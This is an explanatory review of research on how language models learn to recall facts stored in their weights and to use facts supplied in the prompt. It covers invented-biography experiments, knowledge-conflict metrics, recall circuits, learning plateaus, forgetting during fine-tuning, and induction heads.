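# How language models learn to use knowledge in their weights and knowledge in the prompt

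## The two sources of knowledge and how each ability is measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it on a large amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, but the prompt, which is the text the model has to continue, changes from one use to the next. A correct answer to a factual question can therefore come from the weights, if the model learned the fact in training, or from the prompt, if the prompt contains it.

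Suppose a model's training text includes several short biographies of an invented woman, Odalys Wren Tarkington, all giving Tampere as her birthplace. If the prompt is only "The birthplace of Odalys Wren Tarkington is", the model can get "Tampere" only from its weights. Facts held this way are parametric knowledge ("parameters" is another word for weights). If the training text never mentions her, the model can at best guess from that prompt. But if a paragraph giving her birthplace comes first, the model can read the answer there, and the fact is then in-context knowledge. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) distinguished what a model learned in training from what it is given in a passage when it answers a question. They also studied knowledge conflicts, where the two disagree, such as when the weights hold Tampere and the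 paragraph in the prompt gives Leiden.

A model can be good at recalling facts from its weights and poor at using information in the prompt, or the reverse. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored commercial models of that year on factual questions with no outside help and, separately, on whether long answers stayed faithful to a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 got 57.1% on the closed-book questions and 36.2% on the document test, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 30.7% and 69.9%. So o3 scored higher than Gemini on the first test and lower on the second, which a single underlying skill with facts would not easily produce. The gap between one model's two scores means little by itself, because the tests differ in difficulty and in what counts as a success.

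### Layers, heads and loss

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main kinds of parts. Attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. When the next word should be a city, a head can bring forward the person's name or a city from an earlier paragraph. The feed-forward layer processes each position separately, and researchers often treat it as the place where facts are stored.

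That division is only approximate. Augenstein (2025) reports in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that her group could remove most feed-forward neurons without changing a model's predictions much. The group suspects that attention weights also carry some of the knowledge. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* identifies attention heads that retrieve information from the prompt ("in-context heads") and others that store relations between entities ("parametric heads").

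Training works by reducing the loss. For a single token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat. The loss is 0 nats if the model was certain of the right token, and each halving of p adds about 0.69. We can use this to calculate the loss expected from a model that doesn't know a fact. If birth cities are drawn evenly from a list of 200, a model that has learned the list but not who comes from where has a loss of ln 200, or about 5.3 nats, for each city. (If a city name has several tokens, their losses are added.) A loss well below 5.3 with no help from the prompt means that the model has learned something about individual people. To see when this happens, researchers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and test each one.

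### Having a fact and being able to use it

A low loss on the training text does not guarantee that a model can answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, one biography each, until the models predicted the first token of each personal detail with over 99% accuracy. They then trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was 9.7% for these models and 96.6% for models trained on five biographies per person, with different wording and sentence order. Both groups could reproduce the biographies, so the facts were in their weights, but only the second group could reliably use them to answer questions.

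*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into two definitions that work on commercial models, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. A model encodes a fact if it answers correctly more than half the time on at least one of two tests that quote the original Wikipedia text up to just before the answer. It knows the fact if it answers correctly more than half the time on each of four questions, two asking for the object of the fact and two asking for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts in the test set, yet could not recall 25–33% of facts unless they first worked through intermediate text. The encoding tests also show that a prompt can help recall without containing the answer, by resembling the page where the fact appeared in training. Recall from weights here means the ability to answer with no supporting text,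 and a failure of recall is weak evidence that the fact is missing.

### Reading a fact and learning a task

Using a fact stated in the prompt is also different from learning a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hello → bonjour, thank you → merci, goodbye →", a model can work out that the task is translation into French and carry it out. Most researchers who write about in-context learning mean this kind of task learning, which doesn't change the weights. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue for a much wider sense, in which a model learns some kind of in-context learning from any text whose earlier parts help to predict its later parts in a non-trivial way. Their definition includes working out what a pronoun refers to and reading Tarkington's birthplace off a paragraph.

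The wide sense is reasonable as a claim about where these abilities come from, but it is too coarse for measuring them. Copying "Leiden" from a paragraph requires finding the right place in the text, while translating "goodbye" requires inferring a rule, because the answer appears nowhere in the prompt. A model could be much better at one than the other. Earlier work proposed that copying relies on induction heads, which find and copy relevant tokens, and that inferring a rule relies on function-vector heads, whose activity encodes the task that the examples illustrate. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models.

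Some prompts require both sources at once. After "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya:" the right continuation is Nairobi, and after "France: euro, Japan: yen, Kenya:" it is the shilling. The model has to infer the relation from the examples and recall the answer from its weights. Huang and Lee (2026) call this in-context factual recall and analyse it mathematically in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*. A test built on such prompts would mix the two abilities, which is a good reason to leave them out of a study meant to separate recall from reading.

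### Why the people are invented

It is very hard to tell which source a model's answer about a real fact came from. If a model trained on the internet can say where Abraham Lincoln was born, it may have learned this from a biography or from that exact question with its answer attached. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that filtering such questions out of the training data would not rule out the second possibility, because near-copies, ungrammatical versions and French versions would remain. Real facts also make it hard to test whether a model uses the context, because a model given a paragraph about Lincoln can ignore it and still answer correctly from its weights.

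Using invented people removes both difficulties, because the experimenter writes every sentence about them. Allen-Zhu and Li introduced this method, giving each person a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. A program picks these values at random and inserts them into sentence templates, with about 50 templates for each kind of sentence. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) adapted the dataset in *How do language models learn facts?* They also emphasize that no fact in it follows from the others, so a model cannot reach a correct answer by reasoning. This was not quite true of the original dataset, where the city of work depended on the employer.

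*How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to measure both abilities in the same model. It keeps four attributes: birth date (any day from 1900 to 2099), birth city (from a list of 200), university (also 200) and major (100). With values drawn uniformly, a model that has learned the possible values but nothing about a particular person has a loss of about 11.2 nats on the date, 5.3 each on city and university, and 4.6 on the major. A whole profile therefore holds about 26 nats of information that a model can get only by learning about that person. Guessing at random from the possible values would answer about 0.5% of the questions correctly.

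For each person and attribute, Kim and colleagues pick seven templates, such as "came into the world on" or "celebrates their birthday on" for the date. Six of them make six paraphrased paragraphs, five for training and one held back as the supporting text in tests. The seventh becomes the test question, an unfinished sentence for the model to complete. The training paragraphs, supporting paragraph and question for the same person share no wording, so a model cannot succeed by continuing a string it has memorised. The training text covers 50,000 people, and another 50,000 appear only in the test. The model is tiny by commercial standards, with eight layers of eight attention heads, and one training run takes four to six hours on a single graphics processor, so it is practical to retrain it many times on slightly different text.

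Other experiments put invented material into more natural settings. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes injecting passages about fictional entities during a model's main training and tracking the probability of the right answers on 1,800 fill-in-the-blank tests. However, *FictionalQA* (2025), which presents a set of documents about made-up events, reports signs that models may improve on the questions by absorbing the general character of the fiction, without learning the particular facts. A baseline like the 5.3 nats above is therefore useful, because it already assumes the model knows what sort of answer to give.

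### Four measures

Kim and colleagues compute four numbers at regular points in training. In the formulas, e is a person, Aₑ is the set of that person's attributes, pₐ is the unfinished sentence to be completed with the value of attribute a, and vₐ is the true value. M(…) is the model's output for the text in the brackets. 1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over people.

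Accuracy of recall from weights, which they call parametric knowledge utilization, uses people from the training text and no supporting paragraph:

Acc(PKU) = E [ (1/|Aₑ|) Σₐ 1{M(pₐ) = vₐ} ], e from the trained people

Accuracy of use of context, their in-context knowledge utilization, uses people absent from training. The prompt C contains the person's paragraph and, as distractors, paragraphs about two other unseen people:

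Acc(ICKU) = E [ (1/|Aₑ|) Σₐ 1{M(C, pₐ) = vₐ} ], e from the unseen people

The distractors prevent a model from scoring 100% by copying whatever city the prompt contains. A model that copies a city regardless of whose it is will be right about one time in three, so a score near 33% shows only that the model copies the right type of word.

The remaining two measures use trained people again, with a paragraph C′ₑ in which randomly chosen false values v′ₐ replace the true ones. They record how often the model sticks to the weights and how often it follows the prompt:

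Pref(PK) = E [ (1/|Aₑ|) Σₐ 1{M(C′ₑ, pₐ) = vₐ} ], e from the trained people

Pref(ICK) = E [ (1/|Aₑ|) Σₐ 1{M(C′ₑ, pₐ) = v′ₐ} ], e from the trained people

Here is how the scoring might go for Tarkington, with made-up answers.

| Attribute | True value | Answer with no paragraph | Value in the false paragraph | Answer with the false paragraph | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 14 March 1987 | 14 March 1987 | 2 November 2041 | 14 March 2041 | neither |
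| Birth city | Tampere | Tampere | Leiden | Tampere | weights |
| University | Otago | Otago | Bologna | Bologna | prompt |
| Major | Geology | History | Linguistics | Linguistics | prompt |

Recall from weights is 3/4. Preference for the weights is 1/4 and preference for the prompt is 2/4. These add up to only 3/4 because the model combined parts of the two birth dates into one that matches neither, and the scoring requires an exact match. Use of context is measured on a person who was not in the training data, such as Bertil Amos Quenneville. If three of the model's four answers about him match his paragraph and the fourth gives the university of one of the distractors, the score is 3/4.

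The last row of the table shows a weakness in the preference rates. Without the paragraph, the model answered "History" for Tarkington's major, so it could not recall the fact. Its answer of "Linguistics" with the paragraph therefore does not show a meaningful preference for the prompt over the weights, yet it counts towards Pref(ICK). On the three facts the model could recall, it followed the weights once, the prompt once and neither once. Early in training, when recall is close to zero, a strong "preference" for the prompt is nearly inevitable, so the preference curves can be interpreted only alongside the recall curve.

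For models trained on ordinary web text, Kim and colleagues use countries and their capitals instead. They test recall with real countries, use of context with 100 made-up countries and capitals, and conflict between the two with real countries given false capitals. For the two accuracy scores, an answer now counts as correct if the right capital appears anywhere in the first 64 tokens. If the conflict test also uses this looser rule, an answer that names both capitals would count as following both the weights and the prompt, and the two rates could in principle add up to more than one.

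Augenstein's group compared synthetic test sets with evidence retrieved for checking claims. They found that the retrieved text rarely contradicted what models had learned in training, and that the synthetic sets exaggerated how often models reject information in the prompt. The preference rates are therefore useful more as a measure of which source is stronger when an experimenter creates a conflict than as a forecast of everyday behaviour.

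### What "emerging together" can mean

An ability emerges when a model's score on it rises clearly above what a model without the ability would get. People who say that recall and the use of context emerge together may mean several different things, and evidence for one may not support another.

They may mean that the two abilities appear at the same time, which is the hardest version to test because the answer depends on the accuracy threshold. Baseline accuracy is about 0.5% for recall and 33% for a model that copies cities indiscriminately, so a fixed threshold and one set relative to the baseline can give different answers about which ability came first. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares the order in which many abilities appear across different models, with copying early and tasks that need stored knowledge later. It finds the order consistent only when emergence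 is defined as crossing an absolute level, 80% accuracy in its main comparison. Exact-match scoring also makes a rise look more sudden than it is. If a date takes three tokens and the model gets each right half the time, independently, it gets the whole date right one time in eight. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the same ability can appear at quite different points in training depending on the random initial weights, so one run in which recall lags by a few hundred steps would be weak evidence about the order.

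"Co-emergence" may mean that a model learns both abilities from the same training text, even if it learns one well before the other. Kim and colleagues use the term this way. Studying co-emergence in this sense involves comparing corpora to find which features of the text a model needs in order to learn both abilities.

Or they may mean that the abilities last equally well once they appear. In a test of the finished model, an ability that never formed looks the same as one that formed and then decayed. Kim and colleagues therefore test the model every 100 steps of a 16,000-step run, on 200 randomly chosen people each time.

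Finally, they may mean that a model can use the same fact in both ways, stating Tarkington's birthplace unaided and also taking it from a paragraph when one is there. The two accuracies don't measure this, because they come from different people. Recall has to be tested on people in the training data, while a clean test of reading needs people who aren't, so that the answer can only come from the paragraph. If the model were given a true paragraph about a person it already knew, a right answer could come from either source. A false paragraph does separate the sources, but it measures which one the model follows when they conflict, and a model that answers "Tampere" from memory may still have been able to read "Leiden" in the paragraph.

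## How a model learns to recall facts from its weights

To complete "The birthplace of Odalys Wren Tarkington is" with no supporting paragraph in the prompt, a model has to treat several name tokens as one person, retrieve the information about that person stored in its weights, and select the birthplace. Different parts of the network perform these operations, and it can take thousands of training steps before they work together.

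### The recall circuit

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out the main steps of fact recall in two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". Attention first brings information from the earlier tokens of the subject's name to the last one. Early feed-forward layers then act on that position like a key-value store, using the combined name as a key to retrieve a set of facts about the subject. Separately, attention carries the relation ("is owned by") to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Late attention heads there use the relation to extract the right fact from the set.

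Geva and colleagues translated the internal state at the last subject token into vocabulary words, and up to about half of the 50 top-scoring words came from Wikipedia passages about the subject. For Iron Man, the top-scoring words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". For the averaged vectors that enter the first layer, the share was only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the layers in between had added most of the information. They also blocked attention from the end of the prompt to other positions, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, in somewhat earlier layers, cut it by 35–45%. They saw extraction by attention heads in only about 70% of predictions, so the account doesn't cover every case.

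A matrix of weights can work as a key-value store with very simple arithmetic. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, give each input x a random vector eₓ and each answer y a random vector u_y, and build

W = Σₓ u_f(x) eₓᵀ

where f(x) is the right answer for x. Multiplying W by eₓ returns u_f(x) plus a little of every other answer, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles. The right answer still scores highest unless there are too many facts. Nichani and colleagues proved that a d × d matrix can hold a number of facts roughly proportional to d², its number of weights. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can keep its facts either in the feed-forward layer or in the matrices that determine what attention heads write.

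Real models may use this freedom differently. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models and found the usual pattern in the GPT and LLaMA families, where early feed-forward layers contributed most to recall. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the earliest attention layers mattered more. Restoring the original activity of those attention layers after scrambling the subject's name made the right answer much more likely again. Setting the output of five layers at a time to zero also showed an important role for early attention. In a third test, however, replacing the attention layers' activity with the activity produced by the scrambled name had little effect.

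The late step adds up evidence from several parts of the model rather than simply selecting the birthplace. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes relation heads, which attend to the words that name the relation and hardly at all to the subject. For a question about a birthplace, such a head would raise the scores of many cities, whoever the person is. Other parts of the model add evidence about the person. If that evidence is weak, the model can answer with a plausible but wrong city.

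### Three phases of learning

*How do language models learn facts?* tracked how recall developed in an 8-layer transformer with 44 million non-embedding parameters. In the default run, the model trained on 128 biographies at each of 16,000 steps, drawn from a population of 64,000 invented people. A program generated each biography afresh, choosing from 20 templates per attribute and shuffling the sentences. The tests for each person used five other templates that did not appear in that person's training biographies.

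The experimenters compared the model's loss with a no-knowledge baseline, calculated in the same way as the 5.3 nats for a birth city from a list of 200. The dataset has 800 possible birthplaces, 800 current locations, 500 companies, 200 universities, 100 majors and about 74,400 birth dates (200 years × 12 months × 31 days, including impossible dates such as 31 February). The baseline is the average of the natural logarithms of these six numbers, about 6.8 nats per attribute.

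Learning went through three phases. First, the loss fell very quickly to the baseline as the model learned general statistics, such as which words can name a university. The loss then stayed there for up to thousands of steps, with accuracy near zero. Finally, the model began to connect people with their attributes, and accuracy climbed. The same pattern appeared with other learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes, and even with a recurrent network in place of attention.

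Nichani and colleagues proved that when there are many more subjects than relations, a simplified attention model also goes through a middle stage in which its answers depend only on the relation. In their simulation, with four relations and eight possible answers to each, the loss stalled at ln 8, or about 2.1 nats, which is the loss from guessing evenly among the eight possible answers to the given relation.

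The plateau gets longer as the population grows. For N people it ended at about

steps ≈ 0.43 × N^0.81

with an R² of 0.998. The formula gives about 2,750 steps for 50,000 people and about 4,820 for 100,000, so doubling the population multiplies the length by 2^0.81, or 1.75. At 128 biographies per step, the plateau ends when the model has seen each person about seven times in the smaller population and six times in the larger. These numbers belong to this set-up, and a different batch size or style of text would need its own fit.

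### Why the loss stops falling

One statistical explanation is that the model needs several biographies of Tarkington to learn that her city is always Tampere. A single biography isn't enough, because a program that picked a new city for her every time could have written the same sentence. In a larger population, biographies of the same person appear further apart in training. The nearly linear growth of the plateau fits this explanation.

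The other explanation concerns credit assignment, which is how training determines which weights to change after an error. To store Tarkington's birthplace, training has to change what the feed-forward layers do at her name. But the error occurs later in the sentence, where the model has to predict "Tampere", and the error signal can reach the name only through attention between the two positions. Before the recall circuit exists, little attention goes to the name, so most of the error signal goes to irrelevant words and the feed-forward layers receive only a weak signal about what to store.

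To test this, the experimenters trained a reference model and saved copies of it along the way. They then trained a second model from the same starting weights, but throughout training they replaced its attention patterns with those that one of the saved copies produced on the same text. The rest of the second model learned from scratch. The second model had no plateau when it used patterns from after the reference model's plateau, and patterns from later in the plateau worked better than patterns from earlier in it. The second model was trained on each person no more often than the first, so the statistical explanation is incomplete.

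Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. In the first phase, the model learns what kind of answer to give, which draws attention to words like "was born in" and away from the name. Attention to the name at the point of prediction then rose throughout the plateau. The model learned to gather the name tokens in only a few hundred steps, so the slow part seems to be the late step, in which heads learn to attend back to the name. This last piece of evidence is only a correlation, and a head can attend to a token without passing on anything useful from it.

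Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, reduced the problem to one that they could analyse on paper. Their toy model receives T random vectors, of which only the last matters, and has to learn both to attend to that vector and to apply the right d × d matrix to it. Attention starts out uniform, so the relevant vector gets 1/T of it. Let w measure how far the weights have moved towards the right matrix, and let a be the lead of the relevant vector's attention score over the others. Early in training,

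dw/dt ≈ (1 + a) / (T√d)

da/dt ≈ w / (T√d)

and both start at zero. Attention can't improve until the weights have learned something, because attending to the right vector brings no benefit yet. The weights learn slowly, because they get only a small share of the signal. But each speeds up the other, so the loss barely moves for a long time and then drops suddenly. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the length of the plateau grows in proportion to T√d. Small standard transformers behaved in the same way on a version of this task, although with different exponents.

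In the toy model, the weights change before attention does, but the biography model stores most of its facts after the attention circuit forms. The two results are compatible if a small amount of storage is enough to start the feedback.

### Common and rare people

Heads in the recall circuit that learn to look back at the names of a few people can do the same for everyone, so a model should build the circuit faster if it sees a small group of people often. *How do language models learn facts?* tested this by making the i-th person appear with probability proportional to i^−α. Everyone is equally common when α = 0, and the frequencies follow Zipf's law when α = 1. The plateau was shortest for α between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of population size.

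The cost falls on rare people. In a default run of about 2 million biographies, an even distribution gives each of the 64,000 people 32 biographies. With α = 1, the most common person would get about 176,000, half of the population fewer than six, and the rarest person fewer than three. Uneven frequencies therefore improve the final result mainly when the plateau would otherwise use up much of the training, because the run is short or the population large. (They also affect use of context, for other reasons.)

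The toy task shows the same trade-off. If one fixed vector appears in the relevant position in a fraction p of the examples, the plateau shortens by a factor of about √(p²d + (1 − p)²), which is about 4 for d = 64 and p = 1/2. Zucchet and colleagues found that the plateau was shorter even on test examples without repetition, but learning was slower in the long run.

A warm-up schedule can get the benefits of both distributions. The model first trains on a subset of the people, which shortens the plateau, and then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people, a model trained this way reached 94.92% accuracy. The best settings used a long warm-up on a large subset, but the gain didn't come from leaving people out. A model trained on only 83,000 people got 97.72% of their attributes right, which is equivalent to 63.26% over the full 128,000. The search for warm-up schedules was fairly coarse, so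 better ones may exist.

### Confident errors about unseen people

During the plateau, the model spreads its probabilities across all the possible values, as it should for someone it knows nothing about. Once it starts to learn about people in the training text, its predictions about other people get worse. Shortly after the plateau ended, the loss on 16,000 people absent from training rose above the no-knowledge baseline.

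A loss above the baseline indicates overconfidence as well as ignorance. Suppose a model is asked where Bertil Amos Quenneville, who is not in the training text, went to university. A model that gives each of the 200 universities a probability of 0.5% has a loss of 5.3 nats. A model that puts 90% on one university and spreads the rest evenly has a loss of 7.6 nats when that university is wrong, which it nearly always is.

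The arithmetic of the key-value store suggests why a model becomes overconfident about unknown people at the same time as it learns facts about others. Multiplying W by the vector for an unknown name still returns a mixture of stored answers, weighted by how much the new name resembles each known one. But the model was on average less confident about unseen people than about people it had learned, so its confidence partly indicates which answers it has made up.

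Nichani and colleagues use "hallucination" differently, for the stage when their model answers from the relation alone. Asked for the capital of France, it would pick some country's capital at random. It does this for subjects in the training data, and it isn't overconfident, because its probabilities match the real frequencies of the answers.

Trained models still have trouble with rare facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that the quality of models' recall of scholarly references follows an S-shaped curve in a weighted sum of the logarithm of model size and the logarithm of how much the training data covers the topic. At the low end of the curve, models fabricate references that follow a template. The curve accounted for about 60% of the variation across 16 models.

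### What fine-tuning does to old facts

*How do language models learn facts?* found that it was hard to teach a trained model about new people. It fine-tuned a model trained on 64,000 people on biographies of 1,000 to 16,000 new ones. Recall of the original people dropped sharply within the first few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones, and the drop was larger when there were more new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the final damage but didn't prevent the early drop. The model is also overconfident about the new people, so training has to undo its wrong answers as well as teach it the right ones.

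Attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning, which suggests that the recall circuit survived. When a small network without attention was trained on 8,192 key-value pairs and then on new ones, it lost old pairs in much the same way. The experimenters concluded that the new facts mainly corrupted old ones in the feed-forward layers. Further training on people who had appeared only rarely in the earlier training data caused no such collapse, and raised accuracy on 120,000 rare people from about 50% to nearly 70%.

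Later work revises part of this conclusion. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on two groups of people, A and B, whose attributes came from separate halves of the possible values. They then fine-tuned it only on new people with values from B's half. Recall of facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new people, and then slowly declined. The fine-tuning text contained nobody from group A, so the recovery could only come from facts that had survived the collapse.

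Their explanation starts from the fact that the keys for different people have a lot in common, since the questions about them are so similar. In a simplified model, they write each key as

kᵢ = √c μ + √(1 − c) eᵢ

where μ is the same for everyone and eᵢ is particular to one fact. (They call the constant α.) Any two keys then overlap by about c, so each update for a new person also moves the internal states for all the old people, by an amount proportional to c. If the new answers all lie in one half of the list, these pushes add up and favour that half for everybody. Group A's answers lose out, even though the differences between its members are intact. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shared shift starts to hurt its predictions about them, because normalisation (a step that keeps internal states at a fixed size) shrinks the individual part of each state as the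 shared part grows. Training then reverses the shift. Small changes particular to each fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift from the transformer's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

Recall of old facts also collapsed in OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. After fine-tuning on invented people with random attributes, recall recovered before declining again. It never recovered after fine-tuning on real products and their manufacturers, perhaps because the kind of product helps predict the manufacturer, which keeps the shared shift useful. In both cases, removing one direction from each weight update restored most of the lost facts.

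The damage in the 2025 experiment may have been more than a loss of access. In that experiment, the new people's attributes came from the same lists as the old people's. Palit and colleagues matched this setup most closely when they drew new values from both halves of their lists, and in that case recall of both old groups declined steadily and did not recover.

### Gains and losses in real pretraining

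Real pretraining data mixes facts with other text and repeats them at irregular intervals. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* approximated this by resuming the training of saved OLMo models and inserting passages about invented entities, usually ten times, 100 steps apart. Each exposure quickly raised the log-probability of the right answers, but the gain then faded, so knowledge accumulated only to the extent that new gains outpaced forgetting.

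These models showed no long plateau, plausibly because even the earliest one had already trained on about 170 billion tokens and had a working recall circuit. The gain per exposure was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one, but it didn't increase during training. More training would then help mainly by exposing the model to more facts more often, rather than by making it learn more from each exposure.

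Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed, with each tenfold increase in training steps erasing about the same share of the original gain. The paper calls this a power law, though the fitted relation is logarithmic. Gains from exact repetition usually faded a little faster than gains from paraphrases. On reworded test sentences, the decay constants at the middle checkpoint were 0.25 for repetition and 0.23 for paraphrases, and both were 0.21 at the last checkpoint, so paraphrasing has only a small advantage on this measure. Cutting the batch size from 2,048 to 128 increased the gain per exposure but made it disappear after far fewer tokens. The paper proposes a learnability threshold, where a model will never learn a fact if each gain vanishes before the next mention. This extrapolates from the fitted curves, but it would explain why models do badly on obscure facts.

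A finished model can hide how much it forgot during training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared an OLMo 2 run containing planted copies of documents with a control run. At the end of training, copies from early in the run had left about as strong a trace as later ones, but tracking each trace through training showed that most of it had been lost after the copy appeared. The learning-rate schedule explains both results, presumably because later copies left weaker traces to begin with but had less time to fade. The study measured traces of text, and recall of facts could behave differently.

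A falling loss is not good evidence that recall is improving. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained a small LLaMA model for 100 passes over the same documents. The model's loss on the text fell and then levelled off, while its factual recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. Across the models in the paper, facts about frequent entities were repeatedly learned and forgotten, and little was learned about rare ones.

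It is also harder to say when recall emerges in a real model. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B and found that, for facts whose answer is a name, the correct name was among the model's top ten candidates fairly early but took longer to rank first. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that recognising a fact and recalling it also emerge at different points, in an order that holds across model families and sizes. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal states can contain the information for a task before its output layer has learned to express it. That study tested grammar, names and numbers, not stored facts, in Pythia models whose output layer reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. If recall seems to emerge during that period, the timing could partly reflect when the model became able to express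 what it had already stored.

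## How a model learns to take facts from the prompt

Bertil Amos Quenneville appears nowhere in the training text, so a model can name his birthplace reliably only by finding it in the prompt. The simplest mechanism that helps is copying. If one word followed another earlier in the prompt, it will often do so again, and a model can use this pattern even for two words that never occurred together in training.

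### The induction circuit

Two attention heads in different layers are enough for copying. Suppose the prompt is "Bertil Amos lives in Leiden. Bertil", with each word as one token. The circuit predicts "Amos" in three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds a copy of that token to the position's internal state. The state at "Amos" now holds "Amos" and a mark that "Bertil" came just before.
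2. In a later layer, the induction head compares a query from the current position with a key from every earlier position. At the second "Bertil", the query matches keys with the mark "Bertil came just before", so the head attends to "Amos".
3. The induction head copies "Amos" to the current position, which raises its score as the next token.

If the text continues with "Amos", the same steps lead to "lives", and so on through the sentence.

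*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that appears twice. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time (prefix matching) and makes the model more likely to predict that token next (copying). Word pairs stored in the weights can't help here, because the tokens are random.

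The circuit normally needs two layers, because the key at "Amos" has to carry information about "Bertil", and a first-layer key depends only on its own position. Olsson and colleagues tested this by letting each head blend neighbouring keys:

kⱼ ← σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

where kⱼ is the key at position j and σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that training adjusts. One-layer models with this change became much better at using earlier text, which ordinary one-layer models never did. Deeper models improved sooner than usual.

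### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gains from earlier text by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a passage from its loss on the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 nats at first, jumped to about 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and stayed there for models of many sizes. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the change was large enough to show as a bump in the overall loss curve.

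The new behaviour improved some predictions and made others worse. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got much better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name came up again. But they got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The evidence that induction heads caused the jump is strong only for small models. Removing these heads from small models without feed-forward layers eliminated almost all of the gain from earlier text. For the largest models there were no removal tests and only 15 checkpoints, so the heads' formation and the jump could have had a common cause, such as the model learning to combine its layers.

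The date of the change is fairly predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes B (passages per step) and context sizes C (tokens per passage), and also examined Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters. They found that induction heads emerge after about

steps ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

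With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per step, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With 512 passages per step, it gives about 780 steps but over 400 million tokens, so with a larger batch the heads appear after fewer steps but more tokens. Model size made no significant difference. The formula also has no term for the number of facts in the training text, whereas the plateau before recall in *How do language models learn facts?* grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

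### One rule or many entries

The induction circuit works the same way whatever the two tokens are, so a model that can copy "Amos" after "Bertil" needs no further training to copy a name it has never seen. Recall, however, needs a separate entry for each fact. At about 26 nats per profile, the 50,000 people in Kim and colleagues' training text amount to 1.3 million nats of information, and storing it doesn't help the model recall facts about anyone else.

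Training on a repeated phrase in any document can improve the two heads that do the copying, but what the model has stored about Tarkington improves directly only when it trains on a text about her. A model can therefore quickly learn to copy, even though copying requires two heads to work together.

Half of the circuit may also form for other reasons. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models trained without the loss on tokens that induction could predict. The sudden transition disappeared, but prefix matching only weakened, possibly because previous-token heads are useful for other jobs, such as assembling words from their pieces, and later heads can use the information they provide. When the experimenters supplied previous-token information by hand, the highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads involved were among those that matched prefixes best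 at the end of normal training, so random initial weights may already give some heads a slight tendency to match prefixes.

But models learn some kinds of stored knowledge before they learn to copy. Aoyama and colleagues note that earlier studies found that induction heads emerge after a model has learned bigrams, or which token tends to follow which. In one synthetic language, some tokens follow a table of word pairs that is the same in every sequence, and others follow pairs that hold only within one sequence. A simplified two-layer transformer learned the fixed pairs quickly and developed an induction head for the others more slowly.

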